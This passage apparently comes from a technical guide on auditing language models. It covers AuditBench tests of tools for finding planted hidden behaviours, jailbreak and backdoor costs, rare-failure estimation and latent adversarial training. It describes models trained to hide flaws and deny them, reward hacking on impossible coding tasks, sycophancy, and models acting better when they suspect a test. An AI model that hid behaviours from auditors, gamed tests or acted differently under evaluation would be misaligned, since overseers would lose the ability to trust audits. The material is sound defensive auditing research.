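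Other tools misled the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the default agent. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviors. Petri helped with one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But its success on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 to 37. When models were steered towards honesty, they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults.

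The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The SAE found a closely related feature, for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. The agent misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Recognizing evidence of a known behavior is much easier than thinking of the behavior in the first place, so a tool can look better in a demonstration, where the behavior is already known, than in an audit.

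### One case for each kind of tool

SAEs did help in at least one case. A document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific legislation. The default agent found this in one of 16 runs, and the agent with SAEs found it in eight. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

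If SAEs had no effect, a gap that large in their favor would arise less than 1% of the time. However, AuditBench compares 12 tools with the default agent on 56 models, so a few of the 672 comparisons could produce gaps of that size by luck. Luck is less likely here because the logs show how the features led to the right questions. The agent could also succeed without SAEs, as it did in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

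Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The default agent rarely discovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the target writes messages as a user, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Many of the target's imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

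The white-box tools probably failed here because the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools all read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentions working at Anthropic, nothing in them should activate the relevant features. In user sampling, the model wrote the user messages and supplied the missing condition itself. The mail firm's auditor could try this too, since it doesn't require guessing the trigger. If the customer messages the model writes keep repeating the same odd phrase, the auditor should send the model that phrase in a customer message.

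### How much this counts against white-box tools

One commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement called the results a "meaningful negative update" on using interpretability to audit models. The commenter noted that the training against confession targeted black-box attacks, which should have given white-box tools an advantage, yet it weakened both about equally. Another commenter agreed, but argued that the results count mainly against today's methods, since there could be good white-box tools that nobody has tried.

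The design of the tools gives good support to that reply. An agent using the SAE, logit lens or oracle tool couldn't choose which text to analyse. If it suspected a bias about regulation, it couldn't look at the features active in a conversation about regulation. The scaffolded black-box tools, by contrast, accepted hints about what to test. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, so its dictionary may lack any features that fine-tuning added. An experienced auditor would read activations on prompts chosen for the case and compare them with the original model's.

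The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was also far from the most capable model available in 2026, and a better one might learn more from a noisy list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent would presumably also write better prompts, so it isn't obvious whether white-box or black-box tools would benefit more. A fair test would repeat the comparison with several investigators.

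The test models are narrow fine-tunes, unlike anything an auditor would meet in practice. This does little to defend white-box tools, however, because Minder and colleagues found such models unusually easy to read, which should have made them easier for tools that read activations.

A better argument for white-box tools is that if a model behaves well because it suspects an audit, black-box testing may find nothing, while the model's activations could still show the suspicion. AuditBench can't settle this because its models learned to deny their behaviors when questioned, but not to suppress them when they suspect a test. It therefore leaves out the situation in which white-box tools would be most valuable. Unverified natural-language autoencoder readings from Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that this situation does occur.

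### What the auditor reads beforehand

An AI auditor reads its tools' output, and reading almost anything can change how it behaves. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in October 2026 using Petri. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audited two ordinary models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, for three kinds of bad behavior in programming work. Some auditors got no extra material. Others could browse an open-source codebase, to make their scenarios more realistic, or read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. A panel of three models scored the target's behavior from 1 to 10, with about 20 audits for each combination.

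The largest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. These are the average scores when Grok 4.5 was the target.

| Auditor | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

A reader would conclude from the 1.3 alone that Grok almost never cheats, but from the 9.1 alone that it cheats nearly all the time. The transcripts themselves contributed little to the increase. Most of it remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, presumably because the abstract explained what kind of task brings out the behavior. When they described reward hacking in different words, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, though the codebase still lowered them for three of the four auditor-target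 pairs. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

The low scores with a codebase are hard to interpret. The auditor may have become less inventive once it had a real project to work from, in which case the audit missed something. Or the target may have cheated less because the task looked more realistic, in which case the less realistic audits exaggerated the problem.

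For comparisons of tools, this suggests a control that AuditBench lacks. A list of SAE features might improve an agent's success rate because it contains information about the target, or just because it reminds the agent to ask about more topics. Giving other agents the features of the original, unmodified model would distinguish these explanations, much as Cywiński and colleagues did with their secret-keeping models. The mail firm's auditor should also record everything an AI investigator was given to read, because another auditor will need that record to reproduce the result.

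### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted behaviours are useful for showing that a tool doesn't work under particular conditions, but less useful for predicting what it will find in a model nobody has tampered with.

Test models may not have the behavior they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much. The main results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama, though some may still not show it very often.

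A test model should also be normal apart from its planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that it should be about as capable as the model it came from, and points out that most earlier studies measured the planted behaviour and little else. If the training has damaged the model, a tool might pick up the damage instead of the behaviour.

The training method used to plant a behaviour also affects how easily interpretability tools can read it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared several methods on the same behaviours. The methods ranked differently depending on the behaviour, the tool and the type of model, although the one the paper calls "integrated" often gave the least readable results. Nobody knows which method best matches how flaws arise in ordinary training, so a ranking of tools on any one kind of test model could be misleading.

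Karvonen and colleagues still provide the most direct evidence on natural flaws. They found that three kinds of tool that had helped in auditing games did not help with behaviors nobody had planted. They also reviewed four published cases in which an autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

AuditBench itself contained a flaw that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI model to review 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts and found that some targets didn't stop at the end of a reply and went on to write the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with KTO-trained models. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers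 corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. This is one of the more complete audit findings in this research, with a reproducible behavior, a cause and a successful fix, and it came from reading outputs and then checking the training data.

Natural flaws could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Models usually haven't been trained to hide natural flaws, so ordinary prompting may be enough to find them. But a flaw that develops gradually over long and varied training may be spread more thinly through the model, which would make it harder to read from activations. The games described here all involve something the model does, knows or holds back. None tests whether a tool can find new jailbreaks, which are wordings that defeat a refusal,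 so the mail firm can't use these games to choose a tool for that purpose.

The auditor could instead test the tools on flaws planted in copies of the mail firm's own model, much as programmers sometimes insert bugs into a program to see whether their tests catch them. A colleague could train a different flaw into each copy, such as revealing another customer's order when a message mentions a certain street. The colleague should use more than one training method, mix plenty of unrelated text into the training data and leave a few copies harmless. If a tool finds none of the flaws, or raises as many alarms on the harmless copies as on the flawed ones, the auditor can leave it out of the audit. If it finds most of them, the auditor has a detection rate for this model, which is more relevant than one from AuditBench but still covers only the kinds of flaw the colleague thought of.

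## Cost and coverage compared with black-box red teaming

The mail firm could spend its money on a white-box tool or on black-box red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model by sending it messages and reading the replies. The choice depends on what each approach costs and how much of the model's behavior it covers. A tool that finds most of the flaws planted in copies of the model may still be a poor purchase if red teaming would cover more for the same money.

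### The price of a jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models by trying to break them. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they tested, but the time this takes varies greatly. AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed over 7 hours and a new attack to break the second.

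The harder model isn't typical. AISI credits such improvements to extra layers of defense, including separate systems that monitor conversations, and developers have concentrated these on a few kinds of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Revealing another customer's order has little in common with biological misuse, so the mail firm's model is probably near the 10-minute end. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, AISI found that scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

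The research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into their components and recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

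These prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit and puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from the early results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left some known attacks out of the test, so a high price doesn't mean a model is secure.

A bounty program pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The company pays rewards only for results, but its staff have to check every report, which maintainers of ordinary software already struggle to do. A lack of reports is hard to interpret because the company doesn't know how many people tried, or whether someone found a jailbreak and didn't report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell developers, even though developers can usually fix a jailbreak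 once they know about it.

### One-off and repeated costs

Black-box testing needs little preparation, but testers have to repeat most of the work for each model. White-box testing often requires a lot of one-off preparation, such as training an SAE.

The computing cost of an SAE can be roughly estimated. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running one takes about two. An SAE with 65,000 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has $2 \times 65{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.53$ billion weights. If the auditor trains it on a billion tokens, the total number of operations is

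$$\underbrace{2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^9}_{\text{running the model}} + \underbrace{6 \times (0.53 \times 10^9) \times 10^9}_{\text{training the SAE}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{19}.$$

A rented processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 13 hours and cost roughly $40 at $3 an hour. Covering all 32 layers in one pass would cost about $250. Failed runs, storage and slower software could easily multiply these figures, but computing is still cheap for a model this size.

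The cost rises steeply for larger models. Suppose a model's residual stream has 16,384 numbers per token and the auditor wants an SAE with ten million features. Training the SAE for a single layer on ten billion tokens would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations and cost about $41,000 at the same rates, not counting the cost of running the model.

Staff time is probably a larger expense than computing for the mail firm, because someone has to check the feature labels and test whether the features affect the model's behavior. A tool that takes 200 hours to build and saves five hours per audit makes up its build time after 40 audits. Building one makes sense for a company that hosts hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one model, but not for a firm that is buying one model.

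The table below sets out the known costs. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here gives a figure.

| Method | Access | One-off cost | Repeated cost per model | Expert time | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red team | Messages | — | — | AISI: 10 minutes to over 7 hours for a universal jailbreak | — |
| Bounty program | Messages | — | — | Checking every report; hours — | The reward plus the checking; amount — |
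| Automated attacks | Messages | Building the toolkit; amount — | — | — | FAR.AI: $24 to under $300 on the two weaker models, over $14,000 on the two stronger ones |
| AI investigator studying one odd behavior | Messages | — | — | — | Karvonen and colleagues: $1 to $2 in model fees |
| SAE analysis | Weights | About $40 per layer for a model with eight billion weights, by the estimate above | — | — | — |
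| AI auditor looking for edited weights | Weights | — | Zeng and colleagues: up to 2 hours of agent time | Checking every alarm; hours — | — |

The last column is empty for both white-box methods. AuditBench measured how often each tool helped an agent find a planted behavior, not how much it cost to find one, so these figures can't show which approach finds more flaws per dollar. They show that a first jailbreak is often very cheap, so a white-box tool has to offer something besides a low price, such as finding flaws that sending the model messages is unlikely to expose.

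### What attackers spend

An auditor tries to find every flaw, but an attacker needs only one that works, so the $58 cost of the attack on Grok is also an estimate of what an attacker would spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the successful jailbreaks used components anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

Planting a backdoor can be cheap too. Microsoft's researchers used about 2,600 examples to plant each of their test backdoors. If an example averages 500 tokens, training an eight-billion-weight model on them once takes about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which is less than three minutes, or about 13 cents, on the processor assumed above. Even with many passes and failed attempts, the computing should cost no more than tens of dollars. Preparing the examples and persuading someone to download the model would probably take the attacker more effort.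 An auditor who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor could easily spend a day looking for one.

Attackers also benefit from open weights. AISI reports that an attacker with the weights can disable any separate monitor and use basic techniques to remove the model's refusals cheaply. The developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Open models are also not far behind closed ones in ability. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

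A customer of the mail firm can't remove the refusals from the firm's model, because the firm runs it on its own machines. But if the model is a fine-tune of a public one, the customer can test attacks on the public version, using gradients and as many attempts as they like, and send the firm only the messages that worked. Some of these will fail on the fine-tuned model, but the firm's logs could still show only three suspicious messages from someone who had tried 30,000 on the public version.

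### What a clean test covers

Suppose the auditor sends the model $n$ randomly chosen customer messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

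because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A firm that answers 5,000 messages a day could still have up to five failures a day.

Finding no failures in 3,000 random customer messages is almost no evidence against a planted trigger. If the trigger phrase appears by chance in one message in a million, the sample has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The 0.1% bound on the failure rate is still correct, since the backdoor affects far less than 0.1% of ordinary mail, but an attacker who knows the phrase can cause the failure every time.

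The bound also depends on assumptions that an audit can easily break. The test messages have to come from the same source as future messages, and an attacker's messages won't. The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor runs 300 messages ten times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the message, the effective number of tests is closer to 300 than 3,000 and the bound rises to about 1%. The grader may also miss failures. If it catches 80% of them, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$.

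Finally, the bound doesn't hold if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that more tests of the same kind can't reveal this. It cites work by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished tests from real use better than chance, even without explicit clues.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

If two people or tools search for vulnerabilities separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

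Suppose a red team finds 20 flaws and a white-box audit finds 15, with 10 in common. The white-box audit found half of the red team's flaws. If it finds half of all flaws, its 15 must be half of the total, so the estimate is

$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together they found 25 different flaws, so about five of an estimated 30 remain. The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 43 if they had found seven flaws in common, and 23 if they had found 13.

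The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are obvious to everyone. For example, if a model has 20 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, the red team might find 16 easy and four hard flaws, and the white-box audit 12 easy and three hard ones. Even if the searches are independent for flaws of the same difficulty, they should have about ten flaws in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 30 again, which is half the true number.

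Using two methods that look for different things causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If the red team finds mostly jailbreaks and the white-box audit finds mostly planted triggers, they might have only one flaw in common, and the estimate would rise to 300. If they have none in common, the formula gives no answer. It works best for two similar searches, such as two red teams independently looking for the same kind of flaw.

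The auditor also has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. Two differently worded jailbreaks might exploit one weakness, and counting them separately would reduce the overlap between the lists and raise the estimate. False alarms also raise the estimate, so the lists should include only confirmed findings.

### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

Random testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 messages, an auditor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Researchers have been trying to estimate such low rates from fewer tests, often by using the model's internals.

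Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of a specified kind, such as a sequence of Spanish tokens, and used each method to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

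Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the target token more likely, then gives each success less weight according to how much the sampling favored that input. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. The better of these split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, turning 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

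Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it struggles wherever red teaming does. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on activations could estimate the risk of failures that no search can find.

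Such methods have made progress only on small networks. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare probabilities because the two parts of an activation aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead move a set of activations towards the failure in stages. If one in ten activations reaches each successive stage, the chance of passing five stages is one in 100,000. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it.

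An estimate can even come from the weights alone, without running any inputs through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. They compared their method with random sampling, using a similar amount of computing for each, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes useless for probabilities well below one in 5,695, but their method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower. However, the networks were small and untrained, with random weights. The researchers expect that trained networks will require information about the training process, which a buyer like the mail firm usually doesn't have.

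### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Methods that estimate how often a model gives a bad reply to a particular question are closer to practical use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely reply to each question, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

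An automated judge graded these replies. With 10,000 replies per question, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average would flag at least one harmless reply for 63% of the questions. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that, but someone should read the flagged replies before counting them as findings.

Angell and colleagues then reduced the number of replies needed by using white-box access. They steered the model's activations away from refusal to make an unsafe version, took $k$ replies $x_i$ from it, and corrected for the difference between the two versions:

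$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)} \, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is on average 0.0005 times as likely to write them. The estimate is then $100 \times 0.0005 / 500$, or one in 10,000. The original model would need about 10,000 replies to produce a single example.

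In tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match ordinary sampling. But innocent changes to a question's wording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An auditor should therefore test several versions of each important question.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids making an unsafe version. The method starts many replies at once, pauses them at intervals and groups them by their activations. It then copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if two of 100 partial replies look risky, the method might continue 50 copies from that group, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of these turn out harmful, they add 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002 to the estimate.

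In one test on a small story-writing model, the true probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of the method, which grouped partial stories by the model's activations, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping them by a toxicity score instead was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, so the internal information made a difference. Even the best version was unreliable in a single run, because the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself.

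The method also gave more accurate estimates than the one by Angell and colleagues for three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was less consistent. For illegal goods, where the harmful reply had a probability of 0.25%, the estimates varied less than half as much as the standard formula predicts for ordinary sampling with the same number of replies (1,024). For disinformation, where the probability was 2.6%, they varied about as much as the formula predicts, but an auditor can use ordinary sampling when failures are that common.

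Clients sometimes broaden their definition of a failure after testing. Because Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, the auditor can regrade the old replies under the new definition, which is useful however efficient the method is. In another test, they broadened the definition of toxicity and reused the old samples. Methods that sample from altered models underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while their activation-guided method was off by 1% to 2%.

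### Forecasting failures in wider use

An estimate for one question doesn't show what will happen when customers ask 100,000 different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from the riskiest questions in a small test. They measure each question's probability of producing the bad behavior, then study how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. They find that $-\log p_n$ tends to fall as a power of $n$, where $p_n$ is the probability that one question in $n$ exceeds.

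Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 questions is then $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, even though the riskiest question tested had a probability of only 0.01%.

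Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting with questions about making dangerous substances. Using 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Each forecast uses only the ten riskiest questions in its sample, so a different sample can change it considerably.

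The forecast's main assumption is that test questions and real questions come from the same source. This is reasonable for a firm that tests last month's mail to predict next month's, but a determined attacker will adapt their questions to the model. The forecast fails completely for a planted trigger, because the probability of the unwanted output jumps from almost zero to almost one when the trigger phrase appears, and the jump can't be predicted from the trend.

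The forecasts may also help divide a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many questions from a cheap attacking model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time. Always picking the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When the options' results differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

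### A budget for the mail firm

Suppose the firm has 80 hours of expert time and $1,000 to spend on model fees and rented processors. Its model has eight billion weights and came from a stranger, and the firm has no usable reference checkpoint. The hours and fees below are planning assumptions.

| Work | Hours | Fees | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules, prepare the test setup, check the files | 6 | $0 | Nobody can confirm a finding without a rule and a repeatable test. |
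| Automated attacks | 8 | $300 | FAR.AI's toolkit broke two leading models for less than this. Most of the hours are for checking results. |
| Two experts attacking separately | 20 | $0 | Ten hours each is more than AISI needed for its harder model, and separate lists allow an overlap estimate. |
| 3,000 ordinary customer messages | 6 | $50 | A clean result would put the ordinary failure rate below about 0.1%. |
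| Rare-output estimates for 40 risky questions | 6 | $150 | A steered version of the model can reveal failures that a few replies would miss. |
| Trigger scan and AI inspection of the weights | 12 | $300 | The other tests are very unlikely to include a planted phrase. |
| Internal analysis of confirmed flaws | 8 | $100 | Several jailbreaks may share a cause, which affects how the firm repairs them. |
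| Reproduce the findings and write the report | 14 | $100 | The firm needs inputs, settings and success rates that another auditor can check. |

Black-box attacks and ordinary messages get 34 hours, and work that uses the model's internals gets 26. Attacks get more because any customer can try one, whereas a backdoor is a danger only if someone has tampered with the model. The trigger scan still gets 12 hours because nothing else in the budget covers backdoors. Scanners miss some backdoors and raise false alarms, so part of this time is for checking the results.

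The budget doesn't include training an SAE. The compute would be affordable, but checking a new SAE could use up all eight hours set aside for internal analysis. If nobody has published a suitable SAE, the auditor can use the refusal direction, which takes much less work to find.

The two experts should compare their lists after each has worked for five hours. If they have found many flaws but few in common, there are probably many more to find, and they should keep attacking. If their lists are nearly the same, they may have found most of the easy flaws, or they may be trying the same familiar attacks. One could then switch to unfamiliar attacks while the other helps with the trigger scan.

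Other clients would divide the time differently. The skin clinic has a trusted reference checkpoint, so its auditor could spend half of the trigger-scan hours comparing the clinic's model with that checkpoint. A firm that can access its model only through a provider's interface would have to drop the trigger scan, the internal analysis and the steered estimates. It could spend those 26 hours on more attacks, but it should disclose in its report that nobody inspected the weights for a planted trigger.

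## Repairing flaws with latent adversarial training and other methods

Once the auditor confirms flaws in the mail firm's model, the firm will want to repair them. In the safetensors audit, Hugging Face fixed the first problem found by making the library reject files with extra data at the end. The mail firm could similarly block the exact wording of the story jailbreak, but customers could always get around the block by using a different story.

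Repairing the model itself means changing its weights, or changing its activations while it runs, and either change tends to affect other behavior too. Suppose the auditor knows that a table of weights $W$ gives a bad output for an activation $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and that the output should have been $\mathbf{t}$. This edit corrects it exactly:

$$W' = W + (\mathbf{t} - W\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}^{T}.$$

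For any other activation $\mathbf{x}$, the edit changes the output by $(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})(\mathbf{t} - W\mathbf{v})$. If $\mathbf{x}$ also has length 1 and its cosine similarity to $\mathbf{v}$ is 0.3, it gets 30% of the correction, whatever the conversation is about. Only activations perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ are unaffected, and a model with more features than dimensions can't keep all its features perpendicular to each other. The edit may also be too narrow, because another jailbreak can lead to the same bad reply through different activations.

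Most repairs therefore retrain the model on many examples, and the auditor has to test the result as if it were a new model.

### Latent adversarial training

Training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave it vulnerable to others, and finding more jailbreaks to train on is slow. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids that search by changing the model's activations directly until the model misbehaves, then training the weights so that the model replies well despite those changes. The auditor needs some harmful requests, but not a working attack.

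Casper and colleagues proposed LAT in 2024 as a defense against failures that developers haven't foreseen. Their version was untargeted, so the perturbation only had to make the right output less likely. On image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators, it usually protected against new kinds of attack better than training on adversarial inputs did. They also used it to remove backdoors. Later that year, Sheshadri, Ewart and others introduced targeted LAT, which looks for a perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply likely. It protected chat models against jailbreaks better than R2D2, an earlier defense that trains on attack prompts, and needed far less compute. It also helped remove backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

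Assogba and colleagues trained four models with LAT as a comparison for their own defense. Each of their training examples has a harmful request $x$, a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$. Writing $L$ for the negative log-probability of a reply and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert < 6.0} \; \left[ L_{\theta}(y \mid x, \delta) - L_{\theta}(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta) \right],$$

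where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose the replies are single words, and the model gives the refusal a probability of 90% and the harmful reply 0.1%. The bracket is then about −6.8. A perturbation that changes the probabilities to 5% and 40% raises it to about 2.1. The search for $\delta$ raises this number, and the weight updates lower it again.

The training repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request, with a perturbation added to the residual stream at the chosen places. Assogba and colleagues used the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and layers 8, 16 and 24.
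2. Take 16 gradient steps that make the perturbation more harmful. Whenever its length exceeds 6.0, scale it back to that limit.
3. Keep the perturbation in place and update the weights so that the harmless reply becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely. Assogba and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of the full weights, with four updates per round.
4. Start again with new requests, for 500 training steps in all.

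The two-number activations used earlier to explain the refusal direction show why the limit on the perturbation's length matters. The plain question about the neighbor's order had the activation (5, 5), which has a projection of 7 onto the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). A perturbation of length 6 in the opposite direction moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2) and reduces the projection to 1. LAT trains the later layers to refuse even with this perturbed activation. But the harmless question, "What did I order last week?", had the activation (3, −1), which also has a projection of 1. If the later layers mostly respond to this one direction, they will learn to refuse the harmless question as well.

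Training therefore usually includes a second loss that preserves ordinary behavior. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, use

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{t} \text{KL}\left( p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{repaired}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, \delta) \right),$$

where $x$ is an ordinary request and $y$ is the original model's reply. KL measures how far the two models' predictions for the next token differ, and is zero if they agree. The perturbation stays on for the repaired model, so the model has to learn to answer ordinary requests normally even when something pushes its activations around.

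### What LAT costs in ordinary ability

The LAT models of Assogba and colleagues became much harder to jailbreak, but some became much less useful. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of replies to jailbreaks, and fluency is how well written replies to harmful requests are. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Multiple-choice knowledge | Fluency |
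|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

The mail firm couldn't use a model that fails most tests of following instructions, however safe it is. An auditor who checked Gemma 2 9B only with the multiple-choice test would have seen a drop of less than two points and missed a 55-point drop in following instructions.

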